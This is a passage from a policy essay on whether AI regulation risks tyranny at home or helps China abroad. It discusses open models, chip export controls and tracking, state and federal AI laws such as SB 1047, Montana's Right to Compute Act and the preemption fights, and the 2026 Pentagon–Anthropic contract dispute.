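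He thinks little may be lost by the ban, since open models might disappear anyway once they become too expensive to give away. If so, the ban would also achieve less. One co-author has said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. When a commenter objected that terrorists would then use open models to engineer a pandemic, the co-author replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might by then prevent the worst. A government worried about both concentrated power and engineered pandemics could require publication first, and ban new open weights only when tests showed that a model could help engineer a pandemic.

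### Is an open model like encryption?

A critic of Plan A compared private models with encryption. Few people choose strong encryption for themselves, but its availability protects others. If enough people use it, the police cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later becomes a target can switch to it. Similarly, a company could run an open model on its own servers, and a dissident could buy access from a host that promises not to keep records.

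The two benefits need different numbers of users. People have the option of switching even if hardly anyone takes it, as long as somebody keeps publishing good models. Blending into a crowd takes many users. Encryption gained them in 2016, when WhatsApp turned it on for about a billion people, most of whom never had to think about it, but no local model has nearly as many users.

A defender of Plan A doubted that the plan was worse for privacy than the likely alternative. In theory, the American government can already read conversations on large companies' servers, and few people run their own models. Another participant replied that the government currently needs a reason to demand a company's records, whereas Plan A's taps would give it direct access to the hardware. But the plan could drop the taps and still ban new open weights. The critic admitted that open models were unlikely to remain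 available throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, but saw no reason to stop defending them.

Encryption can hide a plan to make a biological weapon, but a capable AI model could help carry the plan out. The comparison between encryption and AI therefore supports private access to models that are not dangerous, which may be most of what a dissident needs. Plan A would let people keep the open models released before 2030. People could still use them privately ten years later, though the models would be increasingly out of date.

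## Does regulation at home help dictatorships abroad?

Many opponents of AI regulation fear a Chinese victory more than an American police state. Their argument is a prediction claim about what American rules would do to the rest of the world:

1. The country that leads in AI will shape the world's politics.
2. China, a dictatorship, is the only country that could overtake the United States.
3. Rules on American AI companies slow the United States down.
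4. Regulation at home therefore helps tyranny abroad.

Vice-President JD Vance made most of this argument in a speech in Paris in February 2025. He said that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that relying on technology from authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". President Trump was blunter in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The next day, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

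### Anthropic's two scenarios

Amodei's company, Anthropic, agrees with the first two steps but still supports regulation. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its limits on chip sales, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Democracies then have time to write the rules for AI and can negotiate with China from a strong position. In the other, the United States leaves gaps in its controls, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. The Chinese government uses them in its army and security services, and Chinese companies sell them cheaply abroad.

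Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments afraid to regulate. It therefore sees the American lead as making safety rules feasible, whereas Trump argues that such rules would cause the United States to lose that lead.

A lead over China would improve safety only if companies used the extra time to work on it, and the lead would not make them do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, and would keep competing even if every Chinese developer closed.

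### What a lead would protect

An American lead in AI would do little for people in China. The police platform in Xinjiang needed little AI, and censors and secret police can manage with a year-old model. An American lead also did not keep Chinese surveillance technology out of the dozens of countries where Feldstein found it in 2019. Anthropic itself warns that cheap, widely used models could matter more than better ones.

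The lead matters much more for hacking and war, where a few months can be decisive. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

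China is also the only other country whose companies are close to the frontier, so the second step is sound. But the argument covers only tyranny from abroad. Amodei ranked democracies that lead in AI second among those who might misuse it, and a larger American lead would make that danger worse.

### How far behind China is

In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

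These figures can all be roughly right, because a gap in scores is different from a gap in time. If the best American score rises by half a point a month, a three-point gap amounts to six months. The sources also have interests. The Chinese government, which owns China Daily, wants Washington to believe that American chip controls are useless, while Anthropic wants Washington to tighten them. A lag of roughly six to nine months is a reasonable estimate, and it is short enough that a rule causing a long delay could matter.

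### Whether the rules slow anyone

Few American rules cause such a delay. California's law makes large developers report on their safety measures but doesn't stop them from training anything. Colorado repealed the central duty of its law before it took effect. Garekar notes that Trump's own order of June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. That same month, Trump's administration ordered the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, the federal action that has most visibly held up an American developer.

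Chinese companies work under stricter rules than American ones. Before they launch a chatbot, they must pass a security assessment that includes political questions. They have still stayed within months of the frontier.

A stricter American rule could do more damage, depending on what it delayed. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and the government takes one month to review each model before release. The lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there, because developers can train the next model while they wait. A rule that slowed research by 20 per cent would be more serious, because American companies would make only 9.6 months of progress each year. They would lose 2.4 months of their lead annually, and all of it in 40 months.

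Even that calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their speed if American companies slowed down. They might slow down too, because their progress may depend partly on copying American models. In what American companies call a distillation attack, a developer opens thousands of false accounts, collects a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts don't think this is the only reason for their progress.

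The case is weaker still against what Amodei proposed in September. He asked democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with China, which is different from stopping alone. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy. That undermines Trump's claim that China was happy, but it also makes the negotiations Amodei wants look less likely to succeed. The fear of helping China is therefore a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a poor one against reporting duties and safety tests.

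### The strictest controls on compute

Fear of China has also led to the strictest compute controls now in force. Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell China the best AI chips, and for most of that time the government has refused to grant one. In the same Paris speech, Vance promised to protect American chips from theft and misuse.

US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed often, as Feith (2026) recounted in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It allowed the H20 again in July, and in December approved the much stronger H200. Blackwell, the newest generation, stayed off limits. But until the government clarified the rules in May 2026, a gap in them apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia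 buy Blackwell chips.

In January 2026 the US government attached conditions to sales of the H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) lists a cap on sales at half of what American customers buy, and "know your customer" checks to keep the chips from military users. The government also takes 25 per cent of the price, which gives it a financial interest in sales to a country it describes as a threat.

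The chip controls have had a large effect, but they can be evaded. Feith cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. By another estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Chinese companies can also rent American chips that are in other countries.

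The Brookings article argued in February 2026 for looser controls, on the grounds that strict limits make sense only if superintelligence is near. Otherwise, it argued, they just shut American firms out of the largest chip market and leave it to Huawei, whose chips the Chinese company Zhipu had already used to build a capable open model. The article also claimed that AI progress had stalled, but Mythos Preview appeared two months later and proved this wrong. By the article's own reasoning, that strengthens the case for controls.

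Feith replies that the controls did not create China's wish for self-reliance, since China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, which the United States never restricted in this way. That is true, but a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia still has more reason to buy from Huawei.

### Tracking exported chips

Smuggling led members of Congress to introduce the Chip Security Act in May 2025, a proposal to track the chips themselves. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways tracking could work: inspections, statements by companies, or chips that answer a signal.

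The time a chip takes to answer a signal limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light. In optical cable, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and receives the right answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. An answer from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this kind of check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, and the check can't show what the chip is computing.

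On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had "back doors", meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get in, and mentioned the American calls for tracking. Five days later Nvidia said in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers would find any such weakness, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys.

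Nvidia was addressing two governments and had a great deal of money at stake in China. Its argument is strong against an off-switch, because someone who stole the codes could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips, but much weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is. But a location check would also be an off-switch if chips had to stop working whenever they failed to report. As introduced, the Chip Security Act also directed the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms and to require them if needed.

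The Chinese reaction is a bad sign for Plan A, under which each country could halt the other's chips. If a proposal merely to locate chips led the Chinese government to question the manufacturer, persuading that government to accept an American off-switch would be much harder.

Nvidia has since moved a long way towards tracking its chips. Its trade association had called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America reports that Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, that it could meet them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would make newer cloud companies outside the United States install its tracking software. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were getting computers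 with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

On the day Huang testified, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*) reports that one of the two other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

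### Why so few people called it tyranny

Apart from Nvidia, most American critics of the chip bills have argued about money or engineering, even though a rule that lets officials trace computer hardware sounds like what opponents of AI regulation warn about. In the conservative column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wanted the bills kept out of the defence bill to protect the chip industry. David Sacks, who thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, was relaxed about checking exported chips. In June 2025 he said it would be easy, because they sit in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons.

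One explanation is that the controls apply to foreign buyers. Even people who want a very small government usually accept that it may keep weapons from a hostile state. Feith sees no conflict between light regulation at home and strict export controls, and points out that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. This position is consistent for anyone who objects to a government controlling its own citizens. The Chip Security Act would track chips that leave the country, but would not require Americans who own chips at home to report anything.

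Supporting trackers in exported chips while opposing regulation at home is harder to defend for anyone who believes that small controls inevitably lead to large ones. Trackers would make it easier to extend the rules to domestic chips, since a manufacturer might well put the same parts in every chip, and officials have already used export law against Anthropic. Anyone who thinks a register of data centres must lead to the monitoring of laptops should be just as alarmed by a tracker in every exported chip. Someone who trusts Congress to require trackers only in exports might also trust it to regulate only data centres.

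The end of the encryption rules showed that governments can give up control of a technology, and so did a case closer to AI chips. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers to about fifty countries. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was fast enough to be restricted. The government then raised the speed limit for exports and did not start monitoring the owners of such machines. As with encryption, though, officials had little reason to keep the restrictions.

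### Copying the rival

Some people accept that China is dangerous and worry that competing with it will make the United States more like it. In 1946, the American diplomat George Kennan wrote that the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping".

He was partly right. Between the early 1950s and 1973 the CIA secretly opened more than 200,000 letters, mostly to and from the Soviet Union, and the FBI spied on and harassed civil rights leaders it suspected of communist links. Competition with a dictatorship also did some good. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because Soviet propaganda exploited it.

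Trump's reply to the call for a slowdown is an example of what worried Kennan. In the post that Chitwood quotes, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. He opposed new rules, which would also have constrained officials, but he did not oppose state power over AI. A social media post doesn't change the law, and the courts and Congress can still restrain a president. But in this form the argument about China favours a government with more discretion, which people who fear tyranny by regulation say they oppose.

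The race is no reason to reject limits on the government's own use of AI, since they would not take chips away from American developers. Congress set a comparable limit during the Cold War, after a Senate investigation exposed the letter-opening and the harassment. In 1978 it required the government to get a court order before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Soviet Union collapsed thirteen years later, so the limit evidently did not make the United States lose the Cold War.

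## How the comparisons entered American policy fights, 2023 to 2025

Presidents and senators cite fear of China when they act on AI, so its influence on American policy is easy to see. The influence of comparisons to tyranny at home is harder to judge. A comparison caused a decision if officials would have decided differently without it. It only justified the decision if they used it to defend something they already meant to do. If officials neither acted on it nor gave it as a reason, it played no part in the decision.

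The order of events often settles whether a comparison influenced a policy, because a podcast can't cause a promise that a candidate made a year earlier. Officials' accounts of their reasons also help, especially private ones. The best evidence would be a legislator who changed sides after hearing the comparison and said so.

### What political metaphors do

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined a similar question. Many scholars suspected that leaders pick historical comparisons to sell decisions they have already made. In the records of President Lyndon Johnson's private discussions of Vietnam in 1965, Khong found advisers using the same comparisons as in public. He also asked whether a comparison explained the option Johnson chose. Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, was an argument for fighting but not for any one way of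 doing it. The Korean War explained more, because American troops had saved South Korea in 1950 but had brought China into the war by advancing towards its border. In 1965 Johnson sent troops to Vietnam but refused the heavier attacks that might have provoked China again.

Nobody has published comparable records of the fights over AI, but the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*. He argued that analogies affect policy at several stages, from what researchers study to how judges rule. The effect is easiest to see in court, because judges often have to put a new technology into an old category, while legislators voting on a bill don't. In 1991 a federal court compared an online service to a bookshop and found it not liable for what it carried. Four years later a New York court treated another service as a publisher, which made it liable.

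In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested whether metaphors change the opinions of ordinary readers. They gave people a short report about crime in an imaginary city, which described crime as a beast in one version and as a virus in the other. More than 70 per cent of the people who read the beast version wanted tougher policing, compared with about 55 per cent of those who read the virus version. This gap was larger than the one between Republicans and Democrats, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answer.

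Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. Gerard Steen and two colleagues reported in 2014 that the choice of metaphor made no difference in their experiments, which included a version with no metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and found an effect again after they updated their measure. Researchers found no effect in a German replication in 2016.

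Statistical summaries of many such experiments usually find a small average effect. A 2002 summary by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and persuading the audience, which means the metaphor explained about half of one per cent of the variation in attitudes. Later summaries, by Stephanie Van Stee in 2018 and by Britta Brugman and colleagues in 2019, also found modest effects. In experiments that Christopher Hart published in 2021, extreme metaphors comparing immigrants to animals or an army did not win readers over and sometimes put them off.

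Little research on AI regulation addresses tyranny. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between proposed rules that differ in aim (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). This can measure how much people mind companies writing their own rules, but not whether the word "totalitarian" would change their answers. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's support for legal rules depended heavily on whether they thought existing EU regulation was adequate, and did not simply follow partisan cues. So if comparisons to totalitarianism have changed policy, they have probably done so by persuading a few influential people rather than the public.

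### Andreessen's meetings

Marc Andreessen says a comparison of this kind persuaded him. In November 2024, three weeks after the presidential election, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings with Biden officials that spring. Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024) quotes him as saying that the officials planned "full government control" of a few large companies and told him not to bother funding start-ups. When Rogan asked what you do after such a meeting, Andreessen answered that you endorse Donald Trump. The caption on one widely shared clip of the interview likened the alleged plan to the methods of the Chinese Communist Party.

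The conservative blog Power Line (2024), though sympathetic, found the account unclear about who had said these things and thought it improbable that an official would lay out such a plan. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and would have been one of the protected few, said of Andreessen's account, "I don't think it's true". Altman had been in meetings with the administration and other companies, and said that nobody had ever proposed anything like it. He had an obvious reason to deny a deal that favoured his company, but little reason to protect the Biden administration, which was about to leave office and which he called ineffective in the same interview.

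Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, answered less directly. When the journalist Ezra Klein played him a recording of Andreessen's claims in March 2025, Buchanan neither confirmed nor flatly denied them, according to the transcript in Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He said he had met Andreessen once and talked about start-ups and competition. He then pointed to the administration's record. Biden's 2023 order had a long section on competition, and a July 2024 administration report found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. That report came out two months after the alleged meetings and recommended the opposite of what Andreessen described. Andreessen could reply that officials were saving the plan for a second term, which nobody can now check.

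Andreessen had given an earlier account in July 2024, when he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, recorded a podcast to explain why they were endorsing Trump. According to Fortune (2024), Andreessen warned that Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI", but asked whether officials were doing this out of ignorance or on purpose. If officials had already told him that they would permit only two or three companies, he would have known it was on purpose. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces a passage in which Horowitz complained that people in the White House thought they knew that only a few companies would be able to build big models. That is a forecast about costs, which many people in the industry shared.

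A plausible reading is that someone in the White House predicted that AI would end up in the hands of a few companies and said the government would watch them closely. By November Andreessen was describing this as a decision to ban the other companies. In July he had also quoted an official as saying that the government had once "classified whole entire areas of physics" and could do the same to mathematics. The claim about physics is roughly true, given the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The claim about mathematics would be alarming if an official made it seriously, but Biden's order contained nothing of the kind. The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results (Defense One, 2024).

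Both men's connections have drawn criticism. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency, and he was a small early investor in The Free Press, as the outlet disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview in which he repeated his charges. Buchanan came to the White House from a Georgetown University research centre that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

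AI probably did not decide Andreessen's vote. In July he called Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains the "final straw". Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) judged that he and Horowitz took the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency most personally. Techdirt argued that they mainly wanted access, since Biden would not meet them and Trump had them to dinner. Andreessen's reasons matter because he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, but he seems to have had several.

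The meetings matter less to the repeal of Biden's order, because Trump had promised it before they took place. Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reported that he told a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023 that he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order dangerous and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Techdirt says that Trump rewrote the platform after his dinner with the two investors, so they may have influenced its wording.

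Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), officials complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for AI systems free of "engineered social agendas". Both documents contain a mild version of the argument about tyranny, alongside longer passages about innovation and American leadership. There were other reasons to object to the old order. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, saw the Republican platform as a backlash against making AI law "by executive decree". New presidents also routinely cancel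 their predecessors' orders. The comparison therefore justified the repeal but did not cause it. Andreessen's most dramatic version came after the vote and played no real part in the election or the repeal. It was still circulating in 2026, when David Sacks endorsed the story with the word "True" in a post that reached nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

### California's SB 1047

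California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a good test of whether the fear of tyranny could decide a vote on AI regulation. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and could have been liable if their models caused a catastrophe. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, which Michigan Public (2024) called a "kill switch". Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to record who their biggest customers were.

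Few of the leading opponents used that last rule to warn of a surveillance state, even though it identifies the users of computers and not just the makers of models. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI argued that the bill could hamper innovation. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Chamber of Commerce also wanted a veto. Supporters of open-weight models worried that a developer could not shut down copies it had given away or control what others did with them. Legislators partly met that objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control.

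The accusation closest to a charge of tyranny was that the bill could send start-up founders to prison. The claim had some basis, because an early version required developers to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but the penalty applied only to people who lied on purpose. Legislators removed the criminal penalty in August. Brian Chau and others who argued in broader terms also opposed the bill, but they had no visible influence on the officials who decided its fate. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, made a much milder case. Fortune (2024) quotes him, a few months after the veto, as saying that regulating AI in this way might be worth doing but would depart from "30 to 40 years of policy".

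The two sides also didn't match the usual camps in arguments about big government. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats, among the opponents, and Elon Musk among the supporters. (It also lists OpenAI as a supporter, but the company had publicly opposed the bill.) Musk was campaigning for Trump at the time and attacked government overreach almost daily. If the comparison with tyranny had been driving opinion, one would expect him to have opposed the bill.

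California's state assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He had already said it would have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by size, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for risky purposes.

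Newsom faulted the bill for leaving out small models, which is nearly the opposite of the worry, shared by Togelius and others, that governments will start with the largest models and move on to small ones. A law that met his objection could have reached far more developers. In a passage that Vote Smart reproduces, he also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier models.

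Supporters of SB 1047 thought opponents exaggerated even the bill's ordinary burdens. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it. Newsom's concern for an industry that pays a large share of California's taxes is enough to explain his veto. The few comparisons with tyranny in this debate were rhetorical flourishes.

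### Montana's right to compute

In April 2025 Montana passed the Right to Compute Act as a defence against government control of computers. The act treats owning and using computing resources as part of the rights to property and free expression. The state may restrict lawful computing only when doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply nearly the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that punish speech for its content, and governments usually lose. The act also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to have a policy for managing the risk.

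The bill's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, presented it as a response to efforts by governments at home and abroad to control modern technology. Later that year the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly Republican legislators and businesses that drafts bills for states to copy, adopted a model version. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio, among others, proposed a right to compute in their own states.

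The law has much less legal effect than its language suggests. It binds Montana's state agencies, cities and counties, so a town that wanted to ban a data centre might have to prove that it had no less restrictive option. But a federal law, such as a version of Plan A or a licence requirement for frontier models, would override it. Montana's legislature could also repeal the act by an ordinary vote, or override it with a later law restricting computing. New Hampshire's proposal would have been harder to undo, because it would have amended the state constitution.

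The law also has a commercial explanation. In 2023 Zolnikov sponsored a similar law that protects cryptocurrency miners from local bans and special electricity prices. Both laws suit companies that want to run large numbers of computers in a state with cheap land and power. The council's business members have the same interest in the model bill.

But Zolnikov's record suggests that he means what he says about the state. In 2013 he sponsored a Montana law that required police to get a warrant before tracking a mobile phone. In the same session as the Right to Compute Act, he sponsored the first state law that stops police from buying personal data to avoid needing a warrant. The second law does more to prevent a surveillance state than the right to compute, because it ends an existing practice, while nobody in Montana was proposing to confiscate computers.

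The fear of tyranny comes closest to being a cause in this case. It accounts for the main clause of the act, which sets a constitutional-style test that companies seeking cheap electricity did not strictly need. Khong asks whether a comparison explains the particular option chosen, and here it fairly clearly does. But the comparison changed very little in practice, because it produced a law against something that only Congress was ever likely to do.

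### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws written specifically for AI, without creating federal rules to replace them. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary fraud laws.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws complained that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules and warned that China would win the AI race. They argued that state rules would help a rival dictatorship, without claiming that a state law on chatbots resembled dictatorship itself.

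Some opponents went much further. Common Dreams published an essay by a writer who grew up in Albania under the communist dictator Enver Hoxha and saw "haunting echoes" of that childhood in the United States. The essay described the ban as part of "end times fascism", Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor's term for an alliance of billionaires and religious nationalists that profits from social collapse. Hoxha's government banned religion and executed its opponents. A clause that cancels state regulations does nothing like that, so the claim of likeness fails. The essay is stronger as a prediction, because it argues that Musk's staff were pooling Americans' personal data from many agencies while Congress took away the states' power to intervene. But the clause gave federal agencies no new access to data, and state AI laws could have done little to stop the pooling.

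The essay also argued that the clause would violate the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. This objection deserved more attention than the comparison with fascism. Congress often overrides state laws by regulating an industry itself. But in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that simply forbade states to legalise sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. A ban with no federal rules behind it was open to the same challenge. The Senate partly avoided the problem by making the ban a condition for receiving federal money.

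The objections that moved Republicans came from their own side. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who had voted for the bill, said in June that the clause violated states' rights and that she would have voted against the bill if she had known about it. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her vote against it would have defeated it. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the ban. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also campaigned against the ban. He had for months accused technology billionaires of "techno-feudalism", an idea similar to Varoufakis's.

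Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important senator in the fight over the proposed ban on state AI laws. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June 2025 she agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying the ban could let big technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

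That vote count exaggerates the opposition. Once Blackburn left, the ban's supporters knew they had lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Her reversal is more useful evidence, because she changed her position within a day and explained why. She feared unaccountable companies, a worry among conservatives since social media firms suspended Trump in 2021. That fear overlaps with the left's warnings about oligarchs, but Blackburn did not need comparisons to Hoxha or fascism to reach it. Distrust of unaccountable companies helped defeat the ban, along with states' rights and concern for children and musicians, but the comparisons with totalitarian regimes did not.

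### The December order

After the ban failed in the Senate, Republican leaders tried in early December 2025 to put a similar one in the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress. Fischler (2025) called it a major departure from the usual division of power between Washington and the states, and reported that Trump justified it as necessary to win a competition with China.

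The order could not cancel state laws, because only Congress or the courts can do that. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration disliked, and called for a bill setting a single national standard. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship by technology firms, the order blames state laws for "requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models". The group said state governments and former Biden officials were plotting to impose a "censorship agenda". Sacks, who had warned of "Orwellian AI" a month earlier, stood beside Trump at the signing.

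The order made the comparison with thought control part of a legal strategy. It asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes a company alter its model's truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. If a law did force a chatbot to lie, that conflict could be a reason to strike it down. The order singled out Colorado's anti-discrimination law as an example, although that law had little to do with chatbots' answers.

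Congress had already tried twice to override the states before this argument appeared, and the summer attempt rested mainly on costs and China. Business pressure is another explanation for the order. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, describe how Andreessen's firm, which manages $90 billion, became a key adviser to the White House and to Republican staff in Congress while it worked for a federal standard that could replace state rules. The comparison therefore justified the order but did not cause it. It does seem to explain the request to the trade commission, which an order concerned only with costs would not have needed.

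Some opponents saw the order as authoritarian because a president was trying to impose by decree what Congress had twice declined to pass. That is a fair complaint about the separation of powers, and Thierer had made the same one about Biden. But states could still defend their laws in court, and the order relied mostly on lawsuits and Congress. Four months later the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

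## The 2026 disputes over government power and AI companies

Until 2026, Americans who said AI policy would lead to tyranny were mostly warning about things that had not happened. That year the Trump administration punished an AI company over its contract terms, made it withdraw two models, and set up a scheme for examining new models before release. Trump had earlier revoked Biden's AI order as unnecessary government control. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was hurt most, spent the autumn asking for the government to have more power over AI.

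### "All lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the first dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person's decision.

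In autumn 2025 officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on surveillance and on weapons controlled by AI alone. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, though a better model could change that judgement. Its objection to surveillance did not depend on the model's reliability. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for, so a use could be lawful and still help bring about the "AI-enabled totalitarianism" he warned of in his January essay.

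According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell answered that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Nobody has produced evidence that he was lying. The two sides disagreed about who should make the final decision.

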